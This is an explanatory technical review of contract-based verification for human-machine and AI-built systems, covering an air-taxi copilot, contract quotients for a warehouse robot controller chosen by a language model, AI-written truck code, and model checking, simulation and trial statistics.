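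The model checker needed some facts about the aircraft, such as how the throttle affects altitude. Without them, it reported runs in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and others in which a faulty sensor recovered before the copilot diagnosed it. The first kind is clearly a false alarm, but the second may not be, because a real GPS might well recover as the aircraft passes a building.

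Together, simulation and formal verification exposed nine errors.

| Where | Error |
|---|---|
| Copilot's design | It ignored the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", which other software was handling |
| Copilot's design | A throttle rule left out the boundary value, so the throttle could exceed its maximum |
| Copilot's design | It missed the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing |
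| Copilot's design | It did not clear the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
| Copilot's design | It did not check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable |
| Copilot's requirements | Misplaced brackets changed how it selected the recommended sensor |
| Pilot's "requirements" | The modelled pilot chose a landing site one step too late |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar variable that it should have left out |
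| Translation | The translator treated some decimal numbers as whole numbers |

The unchecked sensor is the most serious problem for the team proof because it breaks step 2 of the deduction. After the pilot agreed that the GPS was faulty, the aircraft could have ended up using another faulty sensor. The team model was correct, but the software did not match it. The researchers noticed the mismatch while translating the requirements from AGREE to nuXmv.

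The error with decimal numbers had made properties pass that should have failed. The researchers became suspicious when some properties were proved immediately, which is a useful warning sign in any such project.

The requirements also changed slightly in translation. The researchers had designed the copilot and the team model in parallel, and the copilot did not represent a recommended sensor. They therefore checked the closest equivalent they could write, that the copilot does not change sensors *until* one is faulty and the pilot agrees. This formula does not require the new sensor to be reliable, and it restricts only the first change, so the link between the two proofs is weaker than either proof. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and recommend building the software from the team model in future.

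### A copilot that learns when to raise an alert

Later in the project, the copilot learned how large a sensor error had to be before the pilot wanted an alert. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) divides sensor errors into four ranges. The copilot never raises an alert in the normal range and always raises one in the safety range. In the two ranges between them, each alert the pilot accepts makes similar alerts more likely, and each rejection makes them less likely.

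In training, a script took the place of the pilot and was programmed to prefer alerts for errors of 9 or more on the copilot's scale. According to Neogi and colleagues, the copilot's preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. The final threshold depended on the starting values, and the researchers had no principled way to decide when to stop training. The copilot raised fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different phases of flight.

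Davis, the project's leader, reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project team proved every requirement again with the learned threshold. The team model leaves out the learning and keeps only the messages between pilot and copilot, and the requirements on alerts fix only the normal and safety ranges. The proof therefore holds whatever threshold the copilot learns between those ranges. This is a good way to contain a learned component, but the proof does not show that the learned threshold is sensible. For example, a pilot who dismisses alerts out of habit would teach the copilot to raise fewer of them.

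### What a guarantee written for a pilot is worth

Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks and accept that engineers cannot place requirements on a person. A guarantee assigned to the pilot is a prediction of what the pilot will do. It might be clearer to make it an assumption of the team's contract: if the pilot answers every alert within one step, the team property holds. The logic is the same, but readers can see what still needs testing.

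After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, authorities asked the aviation industry's standards committees to address how designers predict crews' reactions. Neogi and colleagues report that manufacturers test these predictions with their own methods, sometimes with pilots in simulators, but that no agreed guide to good practice exists. They add that designers should not rely on a pilot to respond if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or skill to do so.

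The air-taxi guarantee is also weak, because it requires an answer but not a correct one. A pilot who wrongly insists that the GPS is fine satisfies both the guarantee and the team property. The guarantee is also too strict, because it allows an answer only after an alert, which excludes a pilot who looks out of the window and notices the fault before the copilot does.

The 2021 study left the pilot's late and missing answers for future work. Ganeriwala and colleagues later modelled a pilot who does not answer. This violated the requirement that the pilot responds, by definition, and also the team property. In the two-step counterexample, the sensor in use is unreliable at both steps and another is available, but the copilot keeps waiting for permission to switch.

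Designers can sometimes enforce a guarantee through the interface. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the "abort landing" button except during landing, so the pilot cannot press it at other times. This is stronger than training because it removes the pilot's ability to break the assumption. But the button's state would depend on sensors, including one that detects weight on the wheels. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft had landed, the pilot would lose the button when it was most needed. Interfaces are also better at preventing actions than at producing them. A display could block everything else until the pilot answered, but a busy pilot might press "agree" just to clear the screen.

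Another remedy is to weaken the guarantee to a probability. Mertens and colleagues prove a rule for linking such guarantees and illustrate it with a radio message. The sender has a collision with probability at most 0.1. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if broadcasts are that likely, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. The rule shows that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, so no one has to analyse the three parts together.

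Suppose the air taxi's copilot raises an alert for 99% of sensor faults and the pilot answers 95% of those alerts in time. The team then deals with at least $0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 94\%$ of faults. As with the bright and dark taxiway images, the average can hide a dangerous case. If 90% of alerts come during cruise, where the pilot answers 99% of them in time, and the rest come during the approach, where the pilot answers 60%, the overall rate is still 95%. But during the approach, the team deals with only 59% of faults. Engineers should therefore set a separate figure for each phase of flight and base it on trials with real pilots.

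The remaining option is to design the team so that safety does not depend on the pilot answering. In the later version, the copilot switches to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this in simulation. For errors within that threshold, the team property could become "an unreliable sensor stays in use for at most five seconds while a reliable one is available, unless the pilot disagrees". A proof of this property would hold even if the pilot never responded. Five seconds may still be too long close to the ground, since an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in that time.

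This is probably the best remedy where a safe default exists, and the pilot's answers can then improve the team's performance without being essential to its safety. But it gives the copilot more authority, so the copilot's mistakes matter more, including any it makes because two faulty sensors happen to agree. The pilot can still overrule the copilot, rightly or wrongly. Whether this makes the aircraft safer depends on which of them is usually right when they disagree, and we cannot learn that from a scripted pilot.

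## Working out the requirement for a component someone else will build

The engineers who divided the drone's handover requirement wrote both contracts themselves, and asked the autopilot for eight seconds' warning although the pilot needs only six. Often, though, most of a system already exists and an outside supplier or an AI model will build the last part, so the engineers have to tell that builder what the part must do. The finished system may be unsafe if they ask for too little, but asking for too much rules out good designs, and perhaps every design.

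### The missing component

Suppose the team requirement and the pilot's contract are fixed and the autopilot is missing. Let $(A_1, G_1)$ be the team requirement and $(A_2, G_2)$ the pilot's contract, both saturated. The contract quotient gives the contract for the autopilot:

$$C_1/C_2 = (A_q, G_q) \quad\text{with}\quad A_q = A_1 \cap G_2 \quad\text{and}\quad G_q = (G_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg A_q$$

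| Part | Meaning | For the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1 \cap G_2$ | What the new component can rely on | The wind is at most 10 m/s, and a pilot who gets six seconds' warning takes control with two seconds left |
| $G_1 \cap A_2$ | What it must help to achieve | The pilot takes control with two seconds left, and the warning is at least six seconds |
| $\neg A_q$ | When it owes nothing | The wind is stronger, or the pilot had enough warning and still took over too late |

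This simplifies to requiring only that the drone give at least six seconds' warning whenever the wind is at most 10 m/s. The warning time comes from the pilot's assumption, $A_2$, and does not appear in the team requirement. That assumption is easy to leave out when writing a requirement by hand.

To see that the quotient is sound, take any run in which the wind is at most 10 m/s and both members keep their contracts. The run lies in $A_1$ and $G_2$, so the autopilot has to deliver $G_1$ and $A_2$, and the team requirement holds. To see that nothing looser would do, suppose a contract allowed a run in $A_1 \cap G_2$ that fell outside $G_1$ or $A_2$. Outside $G_1$, the team fails although nobody broke a contract. Outside $A_2$, the pilot owes nothing. A five-second warning has this second problem, because a quick pilot might take over in time but the pilot's contract does not promise it. With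 $\otimes$ for composition, the result is

$$C_2 \otimes C \preceq C_1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad C \preceq C_1/C_2$$

Every contract that works therefore refines the quotient, so using the quotient as the requirement leaves the builder as much freedom as possible. If several components are fixed, the engineers first compose those components' contracts and use the result as $C_2$.

The contract quotient is named after division. Just as 3 is the largest whole number $x$ for which $2x \leq 7$, the quotient is the loosest contract for the missing component that, combined with the existing components, still meets the overall requirement. In *The Quotient in Preorder Theories*, Íncer Romeo, Villa and colleagues (2020) describe how designers of circuits, communication protocols and controllers had each solved this problem in their own notation, and derive all the solutions from a few shared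 properties.

### A warehouse robot without a controller

In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) used the quotient to write a task for a language model. Their simulated robot must drive a 12-metre route and stop at a dock within 90 seconds. It must not exceed 0.5 m/s or come within 0.40 metres of a worker who walks across its path. The missing part is the controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate 20 times a second. The worker shares no goal with the robot and is part of its surroundings, so the study is about delegating one part of a machine, not teamwork.

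Three other parts already exist, each with a contract. A turning rate of 1 radian per second (rad/s) is about 57 degrees per second.

| Existing part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot turns at 0.8 rad/s or less while a person is in view | Reports are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the person by at most 0.30 metres |
| Localisation | The robot turns at 1.0 rad/s or less in the two seconds before a stop | At rest, the estimated position is within 0.05 metres and the heading within 0.03 radians |
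| Drive | The robot turns at 1.0 rad/s or less | The robot moves at most 0.02 metres further than its commands imply |

The quotient converts the middle column into three limits on how fast the controller may turn the robot, none of which would appear in a description of the mission alone.

The guarantees raise a different problem because the quotient refers to the true distance between robot and worker, but the controller sees only a reported distance, which may be wrong and is always slightly out of date. Damera and colleagues therefore replaced this part of the quotient with a stricter rule about the reported distance. The rule's terms add up as follows for a robot at full speed, with a report 0.40 seconds old and 0.05 seconds until the next command.

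| Allowance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Required distance from the worker | 0.40 |
| Error in the perception report | 0.30 |
| Error in the drive's movement | 0.02 |
| Tolerance in the worker's approach | 0.02 |
| **Fixed part of the margin** | **0.74** |
| Robot's movement, at 0.5 m/s for 0.45 seconds | 0.225 |
| Worker's approach, at up to 1.5 m/s for 0.45 seconds | 0.675 |
| **Total** | **1.64** |

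An engineer who assumed the reports were exact and current would ask for 0.40 metres. The speed of 1.5 m/s is higher than the worker's maximum walking speed of 0.85 m/s because a swinging arm or leg moves faster than the body. The researchers measured limbs approaching at up to 1.385 m/s.

Similarly, the robot must stop within 0.10 metres of the dock. Its position estimate may be off by up to 0.05 metres, so its estimated position must be within 0.05 metres of the dock when the robot stops.

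### Designs that pass the wrong tests

The language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, received one of three tasks. The first gave the derived requirement, which is the quotient with the stricter rules above. The second gave a mission-only requirement, which treated every report as perfect and left out the turning limits. The third described the system requirement and the limits of all the existing parts in plain English, without formulas.

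For each task, the model had up to six attempts at writing a whole controller and up to six at writing a governor, a smaller program that adjusts the commands of an existing route-follower. None of these attempts passed the task's tests, so for every task the model chose from a menu of 384 ready-made governors.

The tests were 482 simulated scenarios with stand-ins for the existing parts. The stand-ins performed perfectly in tests of the mission-only requirement, which assumes perfect parts, and as badly as their contracts allow in tests of the derived requirement.

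| Requirement | Governors admitted | Safe at the contract limits | Unsafe at the contract limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mission-only | 112 | 24 | 88 |

Under the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12. Its first choice under the mission-only requirement happened to be one of the 24 safe governors, but when the researchers had it choose 20 more times, three choices were unsafe. A random pick from the 112 would be unsafe nearly four times in five, so the model presumably favoured safe governors without being required to. It still chose unsafe ones often enough to matter, and the mission-only tests could not detect those choices.

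The researchers ran the first of the three unsafe choices in the full simulation, along with the other selections. Each met the system requirement in all 30 ordinary runs, but 30 runs are too few to rule out an uncommon failure. The researchers then searched for a harder setting that was still within every contract, with large errors in the robot's position and in the worker's reported position. In that setting, the robot with the unsafe governor broke the 0.40-metre limit in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 0.14 metres of the worker. In the run illustrated in the paper, it kept driving for three seconds after the safer designs had stopped, and halted in the worker's path.

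The governor chosen under the derived requirement was tested in only four runs in that setting, and it stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all of them. A design that failed as often as the unsafe one would pass four runs in a row about 28% of the time, so the distance is better evidence of safety than the number of passes. The unsafe design's failure rate of 6 in 22 is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had looked for conditions that would cause trouble.

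Damera and colleagues prove that a sound component and an unsound one can behave identically whenever their neighbours are ideal, so no number of extra tests with perfect stand-ins would have helped. A second experiment shows the same problem when an assumption is broken. A controller that spun at 1.2 rad/s before docking passed every mission-only test, but it failed the derived requirement in every scenario because it exceeded the localisation's limit. In all nine full simulations, the spin disrupted the position estimate, and the robot reported success while standing 0.26 metres from the dock. The researchers had made a similar mistake in the first version of their own reference controller, which turned at 1.9 rad/s.

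This matters for AI builders because they often write their own tests, which may replace another component with a simple stand-in called a mock. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million changes to software projects in 2025. Coding agents added mocks in 36% of their changes to tests, compared with 26% for changes made without agents. The study did not count failures, so it does not show that the agents' tests were worse. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes four features in one AI-assisted project that passed every automated test and then failed in use. One produced empty output because a length limit cut off the language model's response, which the tests did not catch because they used a mock in place of the model.

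### How much the robot study proves

The plain-English result most weakens the case for the quotient, because that task also led the model to a safe governor. The task contained the facts the researchers had used to derive the formal requirement, including the turning limits. The mission-only task was dangerous because it left out the neighbours' limits, which a careful engineer could include without any algebra. The study does not show that a formula works better than a complete written brief.

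Engineers can use the quotient to identify which facts a complete brief must contain, and they can recompute it when a neighbouring component changes. An earlier, smaller test with 288 governors shows the effect.

| Change to an existing part | Safe | Exact quotient admits | Derived requirement admits | Mission-only admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Perception reports up to 0.80 seconds old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
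| Perception reports at most 0.20 seconds old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position at rest known only within 0.20 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The exact quotient always identifies the safe governors. The derived requirement rejects half of them with the current perception, and with slower perception it rejects all 12 that would be safe. At full speed, a report 0.80 seconds old raises the margin from 1.64 to about 2.4 metres. A builder given that requirement might reasonably conclude that the job was impossible. When no design passes, engineers therefore need to find out whether the system is infeasible or their allowances are too cautious.

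A requirement can also be impossible to meet for a reason that the algebra does not capture. The localisation's limit applies to the two seconds before a stop, and no controller can foresee every stop. A controller that turned quickly and then had to stop for the worker would already have broken the limit. In this case the controller can easily avoid the problem by never turning faster than 0.8 rad/s, but the quotient does not guarantee that such a solution exists.

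The results also depend on the contracts, which the researchers declared themselves. They checked the contracts against the simulator before judging any design, and had to change four of the limits and repair the perception software. Real hardware would probably need more corrections. The study tested only one task with one small language model, and that model's failure to write an acceptable controller is weak evidence about what the strongest current models could do.

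The same model did better when the missing part was perception. A first run exposed a problem with a lost laser scan, so the researchers added lost scans to the tests and the model rewrote its code. The new code met both the system requirement and the derived one in all 30 runs. The quotient could not have revealed the lost-scan problem, because no contract covered it.

### AI-written software for trucks

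In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues had language models write code for two safety-critical modules from Scania trucks. One module blocks the gearbox valves when the engine might run too fast, and the other warns the driver when steering fluid is low. The researchers treat AI-written code as they would a subcontractor's, trusting only the specification and the checking tools.

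Each module had two kinds of contract. One specified what the module's functions compute, and the other listed which functions in other modules it could call and in what order. The second kind prevented errors such as reading a shared variable before setting it up. It was needed because a proof that a module computes the right answer does not rule out a harmful call to another part of the truck.

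Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a gearbox module that passed every check, including a standard set of coding rules that Scania's own version did not fully meet. None of the AI-written steering-fluid modules passed. The proof tool timed out on them after ten minutes, although it had verified the engineers' version in about eight seconds. A timeout leaves the engineers without a proof, even though the code may still be correct, so a builder who wants code accepted has to write it in a form the tools can check.

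Omitting the second kind of contract from the instructions did not affect whether Sonnet's code passed. The model could apparently infer the right calls from the names in the files it received. As in the plain-English robot task, the formal contract was more useful for checking the work than for guiding it.

The contracts took about two person-weeks per module. For the steering fluid module, the contracts were 271 lines long for an 88-line program. The written requirements were poor and left out company conventions, so the researchers had to consult the existing code to understand them. A new component would have no existing code to consult, and somebody would still have to work out what the neighbouring components require of it, so AI may save less time than it seems to.

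### Computing contracts automatically

Pacti, the tool by Incer and colleagues that composes contracts, can also calculate a quotient when the contracts consist of linear inequalities. In one example, a car's controller is fixed and its pedestrian detector is missing. At a distance $d$ from the crossing, on a scale from 1 to 10, the detector must recognise a pedestrian with a probability of at least

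$$\max(0.6,\ 1.02 - 0.063\,d)$$

This is about 96% at a distance of 1. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, less than 60% would be enough to meet the safety target, but the controller's contract assumes at least 60%, so the quotient still requires 60%.

Linear inequalities cannot express "always" or "again and again". Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended Pacti to a part of temporal logic that can. The hard step is removing variables that the missing component neither sees nor controls. In their example, a car's brakes and engine are fixed, and the missing part is a supervisor that commands a speed $u$ once a second. When an obstacle is $d$ metres away, the car's actual speed $v$ over the next second must satisfy $v \leq d - 1$, which leaves a gap of at least a metre. The actual speed may exceed the commanded one by 0.5 m/s. To remove $v$, the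 tool takes the worst case:

$$u + 0.5 \leq d - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \leq d - 1.5$$

The car must also keep making progress, reaching 1.5 m/s again and again when the road is clear. Since the actual speed may fall 0.5 m/s short of the commanded speed, the supervisor must command at least 2 m/s again and again.

When Narter and colleagues composed the car with an existing supervisor, the tool found a conflict that is not stated in either contract. With an obstacle 15 to 20 metres away, the supervisor could command less than 2 m/s, but the car accepts only 2 m/s or more when it is told to keep moving. The tool resolved this by assuming that no obstacle is ever at that distance. Real obstacles can be there, so an engineer should change the supervisor instead. Somebody still has to judge whether an automatically computed assumption is believable.

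All this took about a second, but the time can grow quickly. On one family of problems with true-or-false variables, removing two variables took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. The computed requirement is always sound but often stricter than necessary. It matched the exact answer in 35.3% of the non-trivial random tests, and the tool can return an impossible requirement even when a feasible one exists.

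Damera and colleagues used signal temporal logic, which can describe the robot's distances and deadlines directly, and their software computes the exact quotient. But they had to work out the rule about reported distance by hand, and the software checked it only on sampled cases. Narter and colleagues' method automates that kind of step for a narrower range of requirements. A tool that combined this automation with the wider range of signal temporal logic would be much more useful to a project with many suppliers.

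A quotient can be calculated only if some contracts are already fixed. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for parts whose equations are known. A program calculates the largest disturbance each part can tolerate, converts it into a limit on the neighbours that cause the disturbance, and repeats until the limits stop changing. For two parts, this gives the widest possible limits of a simple symmetrical form. With three or more, engineers must decide how to share each part's tolerance among its neighbours, and the limits may be narrower than necessary. The contracts are correct if the process ends, but it is not guaranteed to end.

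### When the operator is the missing part

The quotient is worked out the same way for a person as for a machine. If the drone's autopilot already exists and gives eight seconds' warning, the quotient for the pilot is to take control within six seconds of the warning, so that at least two seconds are left. If trials show that trained pilots often need seven seconds, one of the fixed parts will have to change.

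Engineers can also calculate how far the operator may depart from the procedure before a machine whose design is fixed becomes unsafe. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes a way to do this and applies it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to fatal overdoses. The operator chooses X-rays or electrons, confirms the choice and fires the beam. The machine must never fire X-rays unless a device that spreads the beam is in place.

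*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) took a shortcut by asking a language model for plausible departures from this procedure and checking the nine it suggested. The machine stayed safe if the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly, but not if they selected electrons by mistake while choosing the beam. No real operator could satisfy a quotient that forbids such an ordinary slip, so the designers would have to change the machine.

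## Choosing and combining verification methods

Once each part of a team has a contract, engineers must check that the part meets it and that the parts together meet the team requirement. They can check a model exhaustively, test the real team a limited number of times, or use a method in between. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes a trade-off in which more exhaustive methods need coarser models. Most projects therefore use several methods, and engineers have to work out what they can conclude from the combined results.

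### Model checking and an astronaut's rover

A model checker starts from the model's initial states, works out every state that can follow, and continues until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state that breaks the requirement, it reports the run that led there. To check that an event eventually happens, it also looks for loops in which the event never happens. If it finishes without finding a violation, the requirement holds in every run of the model.

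The main obstacle is the number of states. A model with 20 true-or-false variables can have about a million, and ten more variables raise this to about a billion. Adding members to a team also multiplies the states. If one drone has 100 states, five drones together have up to $100^5$, or ten billion. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues modelled a team of one astronaut and one rover in Brahms, a NASA language for modelling how people and machines work. The astronaut can do construction work, survey rocks, ask the rover to film, leave the habitat, return to it, or do something that doesn't involve the rover. The rover has to respond to each choice and drop its current task if the astronaut changes plan. In simulations, the astronaut takes up each activity with a probability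 of 25%. The model checker, SPIN, doesn't use this probability and always explores both the case where the astronaut takes up the activity and the case where they don't.

The first version of the model covered a 12-hour working day and took too long to check. The researchers cut the day to five hours, arguing that the other seven only repeated the same choices. Checking the hardest requirement then took only 70 seconds, but it still involved 1.5 million states and used 10.4 gigabytes of memory. At about 7 kilobytes per state, a model with 100 times as many states would need about a terabyte. Shortening the day is a reasonable abstraction if no effects accumulate over time, but it would miss failures such as a battery running flat in the ninth hour.

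All four requirements on the rover held. One was about the astronaut leaving the habitat, which is risky because the airlock depressurises:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(B_{\text{astronaut}}(\text{leaving}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,B_{\text{rover}}(\text{camera on})\big)$$

Here $B$ means "believes". The researchers first checked that the modelled astronaut could choose every activity, which guards against a vacuous result. But the formula sets no deadline, so a rover that began filming an hour after the astronaut left would satisfy it. So would a rover with a broken camera, as long as it believed the camera was on. Both problems are in the specification, so more computing power would not fix them.

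### Other kinds of proof

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a run is to meet the requirement, using a model that gives the probability of each step. The chance of success from a state $s$ is the average of the chances from the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(s) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s \rightarrow s')\,P(s')$$

Suppose a robot is waiting for its operator's signal. At each step it receives the signal with probability 0.8, keeps waiting with probability 0.15 and gives up with probability 0.05. If $P$ is the probability that the robot eventually receives the signal, then $P = 0.8 + 0.15P$, which gives $P \approx 0.94$. The calculation is correct, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the three probabilities.

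Theorem proving can cover infinitely many states because it doesn't list them one by one. A person writes a proof in which each step follows from axioms or earlier results, and a program checks every step. Suppose drones share an airspace divided into blocks. A drone may enter a block only after a controller has reserved it for that drone, and the controller reserves only free blocks. At the start, no two drones hold the same block, and no reservation can change that, so by induction no two ever will. The proof works for any number of drones, whereas a model checker would normally have to check each fleet size separately. However, the proof does not cover a drone that the wind blows into the next block. Theorem proving has also traditionally needed a lot of expert work.

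Reachability analysis is for continuous motion, and produced the boxes of possible states for the braking car. The computation it needs grows quickly as variables are added. Dividing distance and speed into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells, and adding the distance and speed of a second car gives 100 million. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle whose developers used reachability analysis while it was operating, to account for uncertainty about its surroundings.

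Neural-network verification asks whether a trained network can produce a bad output for *any* input in a stated set, such as all slightly brighter or darker versions of one photograph. Many networks are made of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. A tiny network might have an input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and add the outputs of two such units:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

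Suppose $y$ must stay below 1.5. Each unit's output can be as high as 1, so bounding the units separately shows only that $y$ is at most 2. Treating positive and negative $x$ as separate cases shows that $y$ is at most 1, because one unit's output is zero in each case. But splitting this way for 50 such units could require $2^{50}$ cases, or about a million billion.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists tools for verifying neural networks that are based on bounding, logic and optimisation, and says that turning their results into guarantees about whole systems is an open problem. These tools also cannot tell whether the network's original answer was right. A network might mistake a picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, and a tool could prove that it makes the same mistake at every brightness.

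### Simulation and trials with people

Simulation-based testing runs the machine's real software in an artificial world. Engineers generate varied situations, often partly at random, and small programs called assertion monitors check each run against the requirements. Engineers also record coverage, including how often each requirement came into play. For example, a rule that robots must move slowly near people goes untested if the simulated person never comes near one. Simulation can expose faults that arise from details of the software and physics that an abstract model leaves out, but it only samples the possible runs.

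Of these methods, only trials include a real operator. They are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically put volunteers in serious danger, so trials mostly show how a team performs when little goes wrong.

| Method | A question it can answer about a drone and its pilot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Can any sequence of commands leave nobody in control? | Whether the model includes every command and mode |
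| Probabilistic model checking | How often will deliveries fail, given how often the radio link drops? | Whether the rates are right |
| Theorem proving | Do the airspace rules prevent conflicts for any number of drones? | Whether real drones can always follow the rules |
| Reachability analysis | Can the drone stop before a wall from every permitted speed, in winds of up to 10 m/s? | What happens in stronger gusts |
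| Neural-network verification | Could a small change in brightness make the camera software miss this person? | Whether it recognises other people |
| Simulation-based testing | Does the real software cope with thousands of varied flights? | Situations that the simulator does not produce |
| Trials with people | Do pilots notice the warning and respond in time? | How they respond after months without a warning |

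### What a clean test record proves

If the chance of failure in one run is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find how large $p$ could plausibly be after a clean record, engineers set this to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 clean runs, this gives 9.5%, so engineers can be 95% confident only that the team fails in fewer than one run in ten. "95% confident" means that if the true failure rate were above 9.5%, 30 clean runs would occur less than one time in 20.

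| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a system completes $n$ independent runs without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/n$. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, engineers therefore need about 30,000 runs if none fails, but about 47,000 if one does. An unreliable system can also pass a short series of runs by luck. A robot that fails one run in 20 will pass 30 in a row about 21% of the time, so it is not surprising that the warehouse robot with the unsafe governor passed its 30 ordinary runs.

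The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If three pilots fly ten runs each and success depends entirely on the pilot, the engineers have in effect done three tests, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 63%. The runs must also have the same mix of weather, tasks and people as real operation, and the team must stay the same. After a software update, or once pilots have stopped checking the battery, the old runs are evidence about a different team. Finally, somebody must be able to recognise a failure, and the engineers must count every run, including failures they would prefer to exclude.

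Trials with people take too long to establish very low failure rates. At ten minutes each, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours. Engineers can instead run far more trials in simulation, or multiply the parts' failure rates if the parts fail independently.

### Three methods and a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, applied three methods to one task and used the results of each to correct the others. In the task, the humanoid robot BERT 2 helps a person assemble a table by handing over a leg. It should let go only when its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

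| Stage | Method | Success rate | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilistic model checking | Almost 100% | Only running out of time could make the modelled handover fail |
| 2 | 100 simulations | 80% | The robot sometimes dropped the leg |
| 3 | 100 trials with ten people | 88% | Drops were rare, but sensors sometimes missed the person's pull or hand |
| 4 | 500 simulations with a corrected simulator | 87.8% | The robot's software could crash |
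| 5 | Probabilistic model checking with a corrected model | 88.0% | The known faults accounted for the failures |

Before recruiting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. The robot dropped it three times, so the simulator's figure of 20% was much too high. They learned from this simple test which model to distrust before starting the more demanding trials with volunteers.

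The mistake in the formal model was less obvious. Each sensor was right 95% of the time, so all three were right together about 86% of the time. But the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it nearly always succeeded in the end. Replacing the guessed error rates with measured ones hardly changed the result. The measured rates were *per handover*, while the model applied them *per reading*. When the researchers limited each sensor to one reading, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding drops and crashes brought it to

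$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The four numbers are the chances that the robot senses the pull, senses the hand, keeps its grip and does not crash. The first three came from the trials, and the researchers had also tuned the simulator to match the trials, so the results should agree closely. The agreement suggests that the researchers had found the main causes of failure and combined them correctly, but the three results are not independent measurements of the success rate. The trials alone are consistent with a true rate of about 80% to 94%. That range assumes that the runs were independent, which they may not have been, since two of the ten people accounted for seven of the 12 failures. The evidence is still good enough to conclude that the robot was not ready for the factory.

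The crash is the best reason to include simulation. It happened once in 500 runs, when the robot's motion-planning software did not respond in time and the main program could not handle the error. If the real robot crashed that often, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no crash in 100 trials. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash might never happen on the real robot, whose computer may be under a different load, but they added it to the formal model as a precaution.

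They did not try to bring the methods into agreement on the other requirements, where the results are more worrying. The robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations, while the formal model did not include speed. Another requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The model checker calculated that this requirement would hold with probability 1, and it held in all 53 simulations where it applied. But the modelled person was always ready, and the modelled sensors never wrongly reported that the person was ready, so the proof was close to vacuous. The simulation's monitor defined "ready" as whatever the sensors reported, so it could not detect a sensor error either. In the trials, the person was always ready. So although two of the methods had apparently confirmed the requirement, none had tested what happens when a sensor wrongly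 reports that the person is ready.

### Combining methods in practice

Both studies are several years old, and their tasks were deliberately simple. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, published in June 2026 after a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, reports that extending the corroborative approach beyond narrowly defined tasks is still an open problem. It also reports that autonomy has succeeded most clearly in tightly controlled settings, such as closed factories and warehouses.

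Engineers can also use a different method for each part of a system. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) does this for the software of a Mars rover. The workshop report recommends linking the results by writing a contract for each part in a shared logic. The combined claim can be no stronger than its weakest part. Suppose a proof shows that a drone's planner never chooses a route through a person the camera has detected, and 3,000 tests without a miss show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The claim that the drone won't plan a route through a person is then also statistical, and holds only in conditions like those of the tests.

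The report leaves three basic questions open: whether different methods justify different levels of confidence, whether the total confidence can be quantified, and how engineers can be sure that two methods are checking the same property. The last question mattered in the handover study, where "ready" meant one thing in the trials and another in the simulator.

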